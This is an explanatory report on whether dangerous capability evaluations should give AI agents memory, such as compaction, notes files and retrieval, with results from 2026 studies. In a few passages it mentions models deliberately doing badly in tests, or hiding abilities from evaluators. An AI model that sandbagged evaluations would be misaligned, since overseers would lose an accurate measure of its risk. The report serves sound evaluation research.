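# Should dangerous capability evaluations give AI agents external memory and note-taking tools?

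## What counts as memory for an AI agent, and why must an evaluator decide about it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to make biological or chemical weapons, manipulating people, or operating for long periods outside human control. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and so do outside bodies such as METR, a research non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government. It is reassuring when a model tries a task and fails, but a model can also fail because of the way the test works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, so most evaluations lean towards underestimating that harm.

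Evaluators try to correct for this through elicitation, which is work done after training (prompts, tools, fine-tuning, better agent programs) to bring out what a model can do. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that shows less ability than its users could get from it. METR (2024) gives several reasons for elicitation in its guidelines. People who steal a model, or download an open one, can modify it. Users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools, and testers can hardly put an upper bound on what they will find. A developer might also have tuned the model to fail the particular tests while it keeps most of the underlying ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which defines elicitation to include connecting a model to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance".

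A test score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the capability was elicited is only a claim about a testing configuration. Memory is part of that configuration, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that it can change scores greatly on web-search tasks.

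### The agent loop

A language model on its own only takes in and returns text. To let it act, an evaluator wraps it in a program called a scaffold (many authors say "harness"). The scaffold sends the model its instructions and a list of tools. The model returns an action, such as a command that scans a network for open ports. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated test computer, adds the output to the record of the run, and sends the record back to the model, which returns its next action. Each pass through this cycle is called a turn. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle of interpreting instructions, selecting actions, observing outcomes and updating the agent's state.

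UK AISI's published testing framework, Inspect, includes a standard version of this loop. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the loop runs until the model calls a special "submit" tool. If the model stops using tools before then, the scaffold prompts it to continue.

The model retains nothing of the run between turns. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so the scaffold, or the provider on its behalf, must send the earlier text again to provide continuity. Even the plain record of the run is therefore a kind of memory, and somebody other than the model decides what goes into it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, accordingly places the reading and writing of memory in the harness, alongside the control loop and the logic for retrying failed steps. The *International AI Safety Report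 2026* (2026) lists memory among an agent's tools, next to a computer interface and a web browser.

Huang and colleagues use a wider definition of memory, which also counts a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, as internal memory. An evaluator testing a finished model only has to decide about text from outside the weights. That decision becomes pressing when there is too much of this text.

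### How the context window fills

The context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a size of 1 million tokens for the newest Claude models and 200,000 for older ones. The limit covers instructions, tool descriptions, all earlier messages and tool results, and the model's new response, including its reasoning.

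An agent that has a 200,000-token window and adds 4,000 tokens each turn (some reasoning, a command and the command's output) fills the window in 50 turns. The model processes much more text than that in total, because on each turn it processes all the earlier turns again. It handles 4,000 tokens on the first turn, 8,000 on the second and 200,000 on the fiftieth. The total after *n* turns is 4,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, or 5.1 million tokens after 50 turns.

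Evaluators usually cap this total with a token budget. Inspect counts all tokens by default, including repeated text, but UK AISI's *Setting Limits* also describes budgets that count only the model's output, or that count input at a tenth of its size. If the model writes 1,000 of the 4,000 tokens in each turn, the same 50 turns count as 5.1 million tokens when everything is counted and 50,000 when only output is. Inspect still scores a run that exhausts its budget, but nearly always as incorrect.

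Real hacking tests now use budgets of tens of millions of tokens. With a budget of 50 million, the agent in this example would fill its window after using about a tenth of its budget, and something would have to change for it to continue. Anthropic's servers reject a request whose input is larger than the window, and on recent models they cut off a response that reaches the limit. Accuracy and recall also decline as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot", so there is reason to act before the window is full.

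### What can happen at the limit

The simplest policy is to stop. The agent keeps whatever it has achieved in the test environment and leaves the rest of the budget unused.

Compaction shortens the earlier part of the record so that the run can continue in the same context window. Its crudest form is trimming, where the scaffold drops the oldest messages. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, Inspect keeps the instructions and 80 per cent of the conversation by default. Recent messages stay word for word, but a password that the agent found on its third turn is lost.

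A gentler form removes only bulky material. With Anthropic's *Context editing* feature, the server clears the oldest tool results first and leaves placeholder text so the model can see that a result was removed. Inspect's version first removes old reasoning, then all but the last three tool results. The agent still has the list of commands it ran, but not their output. Losing the output does little harm if the agent can run the commands again, and more if it can't.

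Summary compaction has a model rewrite the record. When the text reaches 90 per cent of the window (again Inspect's default), the scaffold prompts the model for a summary that covers the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and other context worth preserving. It then sends the original instructions and this summary in place of the conversation. The next summary covers only what has happened since. This keeps the gist of the whole run in very little space but tends to lose exact wording, such as a key, a file path or an error message, which can be crucial in a hacking task. The failures METR lists include terse summaries that omit something important and wordy ones that use up the window again.

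Some developers do the compacting on their own servers. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary that Claude writes, which the scaffold can request or the server can trigger at a set length. OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item, unreadable to humans, that carries the state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens. If a run that uses this item goes wrong, an evaluator can read the full log but cannot check what information the agent still had after compaction. Inspect's recommended automatic setting uses the developer's own compaction where it exists and a summary elsewhere, so two models compared under the same setting may have different kinds of memory.

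Suppose compaction in the running example cuts the text to 20,000 tokens. That leaves room for 45 more turns, which use about 5 million tokens in total, and then the cycle repeats. Trimming to 80 per cent frees space for only ten turns at a time, and the agent rereads a nearly full window on each turn.

| Policy, with a budget of 50 million tokens | Turns | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the 200,000-token window is full | 50 | 5.1 million |
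| Trim to 160,000 tokens and continue | about 295 | 50 million |
| Compact to 20,000 tokens and continue | about 450 | 50 million |
| Use a 1-million-token window and cut nothing | about 157 | 50 million |

Writing the summaries would take up around ten of the third agent's turns. In the last row, a window five times as large never fills but allows only about a third as many turns as compaction, because rereading uses up the budget. If the budget counted only output, rereading would not count against it and the larger window would not have this disadvantage. Turns are also a poor measure of progress, since an agent with a bad summary may use many of them repeating work.

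With a notes file, the agent chooses what to keep. It writes text with a tool, and the scaffold stores the file outside the context window. Later, perhaps after several compactions, the agent opens the file and the text returns as a tool result. Inspect can combine notes with compaction. As the window fills, it prompts the model to save decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps to a memory directory. After compaction, it removes the saved text from the conversation but leaves a record that the agent saved it. Notes preserve exact wording through any number of compactions, but the agent has to judge in advance what it will need and later open the file to retrieve it.

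Retrieval suits larger stores. The scaffold saves messages, documents or notes, and when the agent needs something, a search copies the matching entries into the context window. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to two systems. MemGPT treats the context window like a computer's working memory and the store like its disk. Generative Agents ranks stored entries by how recent, important and relevant they are. The store can hold the complete original text, so information is lost at the search, when the query fails to match an entry the agent needs.

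Preserved reasoning state is the least visible kind of memory. Many current models produce reasoning before they act, and the provider can return it in encrypted or signed form for the scaffold to send back with the next request. This reasoning includes plans and rejected ideas that never reached the visible record. Practice has shifted within the past year. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, from mid-2026, describes a system that discards reasoning between exchanges with the user, but it recommends passing reasoning back during a chain of tool calls. OpenAI's newer models can carry over the available reasoning from all earlier turns. Anthropic's recent models keep old reasoning by default, while its older ones mostly drop it.

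This state is also easily lost. If an evaluator's own summariser rewrites the history but leaves the last few turns in place, the reasoning attached to those turns fails Anthropic's check that the text before it is unchanged. Anthropic's on-demand compaction can preserve that reasoning under certain conditions. An evaluator who adds a summariser as one form of memory may therefore remove another, the agent's earlier reasoning, without noticing.

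### Where the remembered material comes from

A notes file can hold three kinds of memory, depending on who wrote in it and when. Within-run memory holds only what the agent saw or wrote during the current attempt. Cross-run memory carries material from one attempt or task to another. Supplied memory is stored material that the evaluator or a third party wrote.

Developers' product descriptions blur within-run and cross-run memory. Anthropic describes memory as structured note-taking that tracks progress "across tasks and sessions". In OpenAI's *Building Reliable Agents with Memory and Compaction*, compaction supports a long run, while a separate memory feature stores lessons for future runs. A developer who writes that an agent "has memory" may therefore mean cross-run memory, while a tester takes the phrase to mean compaction. The same tool can provide either kind. A memory directory is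 within-run memory if it starts empty and the evaluator deletes it after each attempt, but cross-run memory if the evaluator leaves it in place for the next attempt.

Supplied memory often takes the form of "skills", which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes as reusable packages of procedures, best practices and operating guidance. An example is a file of network-intrusion techniques that the evaluator places in the notes directory before the run. Memory can also be partly supplied. Inspect allows a different model from the one under test to write the summaries, so even if every fact in a summary comes from the run, another model has chosen which facts the agent keeps.

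### The trouble with "no memory"

An evaluator cannot easily avoid these choices by testing the model with no memory, because that condition is hard to specify. METR's guidelines treat a command line as part of the minimum equipment for a test of autonomous abilities, and an agent with a command line can write its findings to a file and read them back. Withholding a dedicated notes tool makes note-taking less convenient and removes the reminders, but the agent can still take notes. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to stop the agent from writing files, and an agent that cannot save a script cannot do most hacking or programming tasks. Even an agent that takes no notes leaves traces, such as half-finished programs and edited settings, that it can inspect later.

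However, files alone do not lengthen a run. If the run ends when the context window is full, the agent never needs its notes. Whether the run continues depends on whether the scaffold stops or compacts the context at that point, and either is a decision. METR's minimum equipment includes "a way to manage long tasks given context-length limits", so a scaffold that only stops does not meet that standard. Zhou and colleagues note more generally that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance.

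UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* shows that Inspect's memory defaults differ between agents. The basic agent uses neither compaction nor trimming unless the evaluator turns them on. The more elaborate "deep agent" has a memory tool and automatic compaction on by default. In the example above, an evaluator who accepted the defaults would give the same model 50 turns with the basic agent and several hundred with the deep agent.

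## Is giving an agent memory fair elicitation, or does it change the system being tested?

A scaffold's default settings can determine whether a model gets 50 turns at a hacking task or several hundred, so an evaluator who reports that the model failed should be able to justify the memory it had. Memory can be seen as ordinary elicitation, like access to a command line, or as a change that produces a different system, whose score no longer describes the model. Which view is right depends on what the evaluator wants to learn and what the memory contains.

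### The case for memory as elicitation

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dangerous capability evaluation aims to show what the model could do in the hands of the people who matter for risk.
2. Those people can add memory cheaply.
3. The memory adds no knowledge that the model did not gather itself.
4. Therefore a test without memory understates the risk.

The premise about purpose fits most dangerous capability tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". But developers also use the same tasks to compare models or track progress, and then the aim is different. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators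 to settle why they are testing before they decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings. It adds that elicitation need not aim for an upper bound, only for the level of ability relevant to the question. (Agent tests are outside the document's scope, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them.)

The simplest forms of memory are easy to add. Compaction is a setting in developers' own interfaces, and a notes file takes a few lines of code. A search index that specialists have tuned for network intrusion takes much more work, and whether an attacker could obtain one is an empirical question. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that, in misuse tests, evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators make that standard harder to meet if they withhold simple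 memory tools that any attacker can switch on.

Only some kinds of memory give the agent knowledge from outside. If the agent finds a password on turn 3, a note that preserves it until turn 200 adds nothing new. The same is true of a summary the agent writes or a search over its own transcript. Supplied memory does add outside knowledge, because it contains what somebody else discovered. Some memory falls in between, such as summaries written by a stronger model. Even an instruction to record every password gives the agent a small piece of strategy that it might not have thought of.

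An agent's own notes can still make it more capable. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might reach the required skill through in-context learning, which means learning from the text in its context window without further training. With memory, this learning can continue beyond a single window. An attacker's agent would improve in the same way, which is a reason to include memory in the test.

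The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that memory helps. Notes can be wrong, and an agent can waste turns reading them. But an attacker who found that notes made the agent worse would turn them off, so the evaluator wants the better of the results with and without memory. Adding the option can't lower that result, but it can inflate the estimate. If the evaluator tries ten memory designs on the test tasks and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. The International Network recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting results from another, and it calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

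### The case against

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that recovery from errors and coherence over a long task are properties of the harness, because a model keeps nothing between turns except what the harness puts back into its context. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise call memory "largely a harness-level construct". In their example, a model solves a long task when it can search its history, but the same model fails when the harness drops the oldest messages.

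The model still deserves some credit for what it does with memory, because the harness provides an empty file and the model decides what to write in it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-6 Astra playing unfamiliar puzzle games with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. The model invented a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and plans, and its notes were more precise and held more information than those of other models. A model that took worse notes would have gained less from the same harness.

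A second objection is that the possible programs are endless. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), one attempt to standardise how people describe them, defines the harness as everything the model needs and does not itself supply. That definition has no natural limit, and some agents now modify their own harnesses. Barnett and Thiergart concede that there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the buffer-overflow flaws in one benchmark, but 71 per cent on a single attempt with a new scaffold from Project Naptime. An evaluator who adds a notes file therefore can't be sure that a later change won't matter as much.

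The objection about comparing models has the most force. Suppose two models attempt the same tasks with and without a notes file:

| Hypothetical success rate | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 52% |

Model B scores higher than Model A without notes but lower with them. Zhang and colleagues divide the variance in such a grid into three parts: differences between the models' averages, differences between the harnesses' averages, and the interaction, which occurs when a harness helps one model more than another. Here the models average 50 and 51 per cent, so the difference between them accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance. Notes account for about 60 per cent and the interaction for about 40 per cent. Anyone who compared Model A with notes to Model B without them would credit the model with a gain that came mostly from the notes.

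Zhang and colleagues argue that real results often look like this on long tasks when the models are of similar strength, but the evidence is more mixed than their argument suggests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 chains of coding requests under three harnesses, and compared each run with the same model's run under a simple fourth harness. The two runs got the same verdict on 67 to 90 per cent of the chains. When both runs failed, they first failed at the same request slightly more than half the time. These findings suggest that changing the harness leaves many results unchanged, but they are limited evidence about memory, because each harness started afresh for every request and only the code carried over.

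### Comparison and risk need different tests

To compare models, an evaluator needs their scores under one fixed harness. Zhu and colleagues liken this to a wind tunnel, which fixes the air speed so that only the wing varies. To assess risk, the evaluator needs the maximum of *B*(*M*, *H*), the score of model *M* under harness *H*, over all the harnesses that a given attacker could build. Suppose, in the example above, that a success rate of 55 per cent would be dangerous. Model A can exceed that rate, so it is dangerous even though its average is nearly the same as that of Model B, which did not exceed the rate in the test.

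This also makes the unlimited number of possible programs less of a problem, because the evaluator only needs to search them at least as well as the attacker would. That may still be hard, especially if the attacker is a state, but evaluators can use evidence to argue about whether their effort and skill match the attacker's.

Zhu and colleagues explicitly limit their proposal to comparing models and leave agent products free to vary. But they defend controlled tests by analogy with a written examination, arguing that "a candidate who fails the examination is unlikely to succeed in practice". A safety evaluator can't assume this. If the examination takes away notes that candidates would have in real work, some who fail will succeed in practice, and missing these candidates is the most important error to avoid in dangerous capability evaluations.

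### Why there is no neutral baseline

Even a plain scaffold can have a memory policy, so a test without added memory tools may still affect what the model remembers. In a 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o, METR used what it called relatively simple scaffolding, with a command line, a Python tool and a way to submit answers. When the record grew too long, this scaffold deleted the middle and kept the instructions, the first few actions and the most recent ones. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, also has a memory policy, since it lets the model carry its own notes forward. Zhang and colleagues accept a single fixed harness as one valid way to compare models, but concede that the design choices in any such harness interact with the properties of particular models.

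OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the benchmark's generic harness removed something the model had learned to rely on. At that time, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped old messages once the history reached a set length. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and to summaries of long conversations, and it runs its products the same way. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores. But the mechanism is plausible, and ARC Prize has since decided to report results both with its own notes-based harness and with the developer's memory features, because it regards them as answers to different questions.

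Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss a version of this argument about people in *The extended mind*. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it plays the role that memory plays in anyone else. They consider the objection that real thinking is the "Naked Mind", the portable package a person has without any aids. They grant that this package is interesting in its own right, but hold that what matters is whether a resource is reliably available when needed. They add that brains may develop differently depending on the aids people learn with, which resembles OpenAI's complaint about the generic harness.

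*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) directly compares a harness to Otto's notebook, since the harness stores facts and logs that the agent can look up. How well the comparison fits depends on the kind of memory. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) sets out Clark and Chalmers's conditions: Otto uses the notebook constantly, can easily reach its contents, and automatically trusts them. A compaction summary comes close to meeting these conditions because the scaffold includes it in the model's context on every turn. A notes file fits less well because the model may not open it.

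However, an expert's hacking manual could meet all three of the test's conditions if the scaffold always inserted it. Clark and Chalmers tentatively suggest a fourth condition, that the thinker consciously endorsed the information in the past, and only this one would exclude the manual. So deciding where the agent ends doesn't settle which memory is fair. An evaluator also has to ask who wrote the material and what the evaluation is for.

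### Which memory failures should an evaluator fix?

METR's 2024 guidelines offer a more practical approach. They sort an agent's failures into three classes according to how easily more elicitation could remove them:

- A spurious failure has a general fix that takes little effort, such as a correction to the scaffold or a small amount of training. The evaluator should fix all of these, even when they first appear in the final test, by repairing the run, repeating it or counting it as a success.
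- A real failure has no obvious fix. The evaluator should try to remove such failures on a separate set of development tasks, but leave any that occur in the final test.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on others. The evaluator can either treat it as spurious or work on it using the development tasks and then leave what remains.

METR classified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed GPT-4o runs, judging 51 per cent spurious, 45 per cent real and 4 per cent tradeoffs. None of the five most common types of mistake was labelled a memory failure. But a mistake with a label such as "bad plan" could have happened because the scaffold had deleted a finding from the middle of the agent's record, so the figures don't show how often memory problems caused the mistakes.

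Memory problems can be spurious failures, real failures or tradeoffs. If a bug cuts off the task instructions, the failure is spurious. The guidelines call a failure real if the agent cannot compress its current state and the lessons of a long task into the space available, or if the model struggles to use information from earlier in its context. A summary that omits something important, or is so long that the agent runs out of room, is a tradeoff.

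Tradeoffs are hard to distinguish from real failures. An agent that loses a password during compaction may have written too short a summary, or it may have had too much information to keep. The evaluator may patch the run only in the first case. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 40 runs and loses vital information in six of the failures. Its score is 65 per cent if the evaluator classes those six failures as tradeoffs and counts them as successes, but 50 per cent if the evaluator classes them as real.

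Whether a failure counts as real or spurious also changes as tools improve. METR counts a limitation as real when the scaffold that would remove it is hard to design or build, as good compaction was in 2024. Developers now provide compaction as a setting, so a run that fails because nobody turned it on looks like a spurious failure, with an easy fix that works for nearly any long task. Failing despite good compaction still counts as a real failure. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork and had not tested whether failures naturally fall into these classes.

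An evaluator should therefore improve the memory system on development tasks and then leave it alone. Fixing a bug during the final test is still legitimate. Restoring a particular lost password is harder to justify, because the agent may have been unable to manage the information, and restoring it would hide that failure.

The guidelines make a similar distinction for knowledge, which matters when evaluators supply the agent's memory. If the agent fails because it lacks a few facts that would be useful on every task, such as the date or how its tools work, the failure is spurious and the evaluator can put those facts in the prompt. Failing for lack of a hint that only one task requires is a real failure.

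### Whose behaviour is the test meant to bound?

Evaluators use elicitation to put an upper limit on two different dangers, and the right memory for one can be wrong for the other.

Human-bounding elicitation tries to measure how much harm a person could do by prompting, modifying or building tools around the model. A team of testers stands in for that person, and the result is reassuring only if the team is at least as capable. A hundred full-time specialists might be a good substitute for a lone criminal, but no team can stand in for every researcher who will publish a better scaffold in the next two years, so the limit they find on harm holds only for a particular time. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the test as memory tools improve and respond to what it finds. If it has made the weights public, it can still repeat the test but can't withdraw the model.

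For this purpose, evaluators can fairly give an agent memory from an outside source if the attacker they are modelling could have supplied the same memory. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources. Memory can vary in the same way, from a default setting for an amateur to a specialist library for a well-funded group.

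Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to estimate what a model might do in deployment if something it encounters there unlocks behaviour that the test did not reveal. The usual worry is that a model deliberately does badly in tests. When deciding whether to provide memory, the evaluator has to consider the memory that the deployed agent will have or could create for itself. If a company lets an agent keep notes for months, the agent will act partly on those notes, and an afternoon's test that starts with an empty file won't reproduce them. However, testing with a library of intrusion techniques reveals little about an office agent that will never have access to one.

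Barnett and Thiergart think under-elicitation is more worrying for autonomous systems than for misuse, since a misaligned system might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. Giving the agent memory doesn't solve this, because a model that is hiding an ability can hide it even when it has a notes file. Memory does remove the more ordinary possibility that the agent failed because it forgot.

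### Six cases

Automatic compaction is fair elicitation for both purposes. Its content comes from the run, an attacker can get it by changing a setting, and developers use it in their own products. The main condition is that the model under test, or its developer's standard service, writes the summaries. If a stronger model writes them, the score measures the two models together.

A notes file is fair for the same reasons, provided that it starts blank. OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep such notes across context windows in Codex, its coding agent, because repeated compaction can lose detail. A general reminder to save important findings is harmless, since it would suit any long task. But a template with headings such as "machines not yet searched" and "passwords not yet tried" gives the agent a small plan of attack, so evaluators shouldn't provide one when they are testing whether the agent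 can plan an attack itself.

Search over the agent's own transcript also adds no outside knowledge, because everything in the store has already passed through the agent's context, but it does leave the agent with less to remember by itself. With a plain keyword search, the agent has to realise that it has forgotten something and think of a query. If the scaffold chooses relevant passages and inserts them automatically, the agent needs to do neither. Both versions are fair for estimating misuse risk, since an attacker could use either. For a claim about how well the model manages a long task by itself, keyword search is the better test, and the evaluator should say which version the agent had.

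When an agent starts with its own notes from a failed attempt, the score measures its success on a second try. Real attackers do try again, and an agent that learns from failure is more dangerous than one that doesn't. However, test environments usually reset between attempts, so the agent meets the same network its notes describe, while a real target may have changed its passwords or noticed the intrusion.

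Sharing notes between attempts also invalidates the usual arithmetic for repeated attempts, which assumes that they are independent. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 41 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. With shared notes, the chance could be higher because the agent learns, or lower because it keeps relying on the same mistake. Shared notes are fair if the evaluator reports the result as a series of linked attempts and counts the tokens from all of them. In evaluations of autonomous risk, they are appropriate when the deployed agent would keep its memory between sessions.

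The premise that memory adds no outside knowledge no longer holds when another model wrote the playbook. Advice on how to use the tools or check one's work resembles the general facts that METR would let an evaluator put in any prompt. But a sequence of steps for the test's target is a hint, and may contain the hard part of the task. The combination is still worth testing for misuse, because an attacker can use two models, but the evaluator has to know who can get the playbook. If a public model can write it, an attacker can get it too. If it came from a developer's unreleased model, the test represents an attacker who may not exist yet. In either case, a success shows what the two models can do together and doesn't establish that the tested model could have worked out the method itself.

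Giving the agent a curated expert library is the furthest from testing the model alone. It is fair only when the evaluator means to represent attackers who have such expertise, and the claim should name those attackers. Even then, a high score is ambiguous, because a much weaker model might also score well with the library. Giving the same library to an older model would help show how much the new one contributes. ARC Prize similarly treats results from a set-up that lets the model run its own code as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In tests of autonomous risk, an agent with web access could find a public manual itself, so supplying one mainly saves the search. But a test that supplies private expertise overstates what the agent could do on its own.

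## How much does memory change performance on long tasks?

The case for giving an agent memory depends on whether memory can raise its score. Several studies from 2026 tested this by varying what the agent could remember while keeping the model and tasks the same. Their results range from a gain of 80 percentage points to a clear loss. The tasks are mostly puzzles, programming and customer service, not dangerous activities, but the results help show when memory matters.

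### Two kinds of memory in the same puzzle games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and the rules by exploring, then apply them on later levels, so forgetting earlier turns is a serious disadvantage. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people take.

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on these games under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only its own notes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

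| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

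The two harnesses give the model different kinds of memory, so the comparison doesn't show how Astra would perform with none. It might score far below 62.7 per cent if it couldn't keep notes. But an evaluator who gave Astra a reasonable notes system, and truthfully reported that it had memory, would still have badly underestimated its capabilities.

The gap depends on how much the model reasons. With notes alone, its score varies from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent across effort settings, while with the Provider Adapter it hardly varies. A likely reason is that a model that loses its reasoning after every move can partly make up for the loss by thinking the position through again. This repeated reasoning is expensive, and at the same effort setting the Provider Adapter runs cost 34 to 60 per cent less than the notes-only runs. They also used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved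 under both harnesses.

The gap in the bottom row is still more than 60 points, and preserved reasoning can't explain it if Astra wrote no hidden reasoning at that setting. Compaction, or the longer record of play that it condenses, may therefore matter as much as the preserved reasoning. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than average several, so the dip at low effort and the differences within the Provider Adapter column could be chance. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points or more in every row.

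ARC Prize publishes both results because it uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

The experiment behind OpenAI's complaint about the older generic harness also suggests that memory helps. In July 2026 OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, first with that harness and then with retained reasoning and compaction. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. It reports that both settings helped, but gives a score only for the two together.

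### Notes and reminders

Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 reports a test in which Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 played Slay the Spire, a deck-building game, with and without persistent note files. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the last act of the game three times as often.

These ratios could describe a gain of 30 points against 10, or of 3 points against 1. The announcement gives neither the scores nor the number of games, and the contents list of Anthropic's system card for the model has no section on Slay the Spire. It is also unclear whether the files carried over from one game to the next. If they did, the result concerns cross-run memory, and some of the gain came from practice. The test is evidence that a newer model can make better use of notes, but it doesn't show how much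 notes improve performance.

Notes only help if the agent consults them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Remember When It Matters* that agents often ignore information that is still in their context window. For example, an agent may identify a requirement and then violate it while fixing an unrelated bug. To address this, they added a second model that reads the latest eight messages at every step and updates a bank of facts and past attempts. It then either adds a short reminder to the agent's next request or does nothing. In one customer-service task, a passenger claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary member. The agent without reminders paid compensation based on the passenger's claim, while the other agent received a reminder to rely on the records.

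| Success rate | Agent | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (278 customer-service tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 command-line tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |

Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders in all four rows, so Sonnet 4.5 had help from a stronger model as well as memory. One of the study's comparisons suggests that this help mattered more than the memory. When Wu and colleagues removed the memory bank and let Opus 4.6 comment on only the recent messages, Sonnet 4.5 still scored 60.8 per cent on τ²-Bench, against 61.2 per cent for the full system in the same comparison. The bank made the gains more even, however. Without it, Sonnet 4.5 did better on telecom tasks but fell below its unaided score on airline tasks.

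The rows in which Opus 4.6 reminded itself are a cleaner test of memory. In those rows it gained seven tasks out of 278 and two out of 85, too few to rule out chance.

### Compaction

*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a study of compaction that also uses Terminal-Bench, replaces the usual summary with fixed rules. When the context reaches a set size, the program drops tool results longer than 500 characters, cuts each tool call to its name and main arguments, and trims the model's thoughts to 300 characters. It keeps the task description and the most recent turns whole. At the next compaction, it deletes the text it compacted before, so it never compresses anything twice.

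The reasoning is that a model may treat a mostly correct summary as complete and not go back to the files. If the record has many obvious gaps but shows which command produced each missing result, the model can run those commands again.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 solved 59.2 per cent of tasks with its full context window, 61.4 per cent when the program compacted the context at either 32,000 or 16,000 tokens, and 50.0 per cent at 8,000. GLM 5.1, another open-weight model, solved 49.8 per cent with its full window and 54.3 per cent at 16,000 tokens. Results varied by several points between runs, so the improvements could be noise. The safer conclusion is that these agents could work with a small fraction of their windows without measurable loss.

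The result was very different on KernelBench, where the agent writes faster code for graphics processors and can keep improving it for as long as the run lasts. Nguyen and colleagues gave Kimi K2.7 up to 200 steps on each of 50 problems. Without compaction, the code ran on average 1.30 times as fast as the standard version, and 98 per cent of the runs filled the 256,000-token window and ended early, half of them by about step 99. With compaction at 128,000 tokens, the average rose to 2.23 times, and with 400 steps it rose to 3.58 times.

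Some of that gain comes from spending more, since the compacted runs lasted longer. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared the two arrangements at equal total cost, the agent with compaction still reached 2.02 times, compared with 1.30 times for the other arrangement.

Using some method of compaction mattered more than which method was used. With 400 steps, ordinary summaries gave a speed-up of 3.47 times at $8.10 per problem, and the rule-based method gave 3.58 times at $8.32. A sliding window, which is a form of trimming, gave 2.86 times at $21.52. It cost more because each change to the beginning of the text prevents the provider from reusing its earlier processing. Even the sliding window did much better than stopping.

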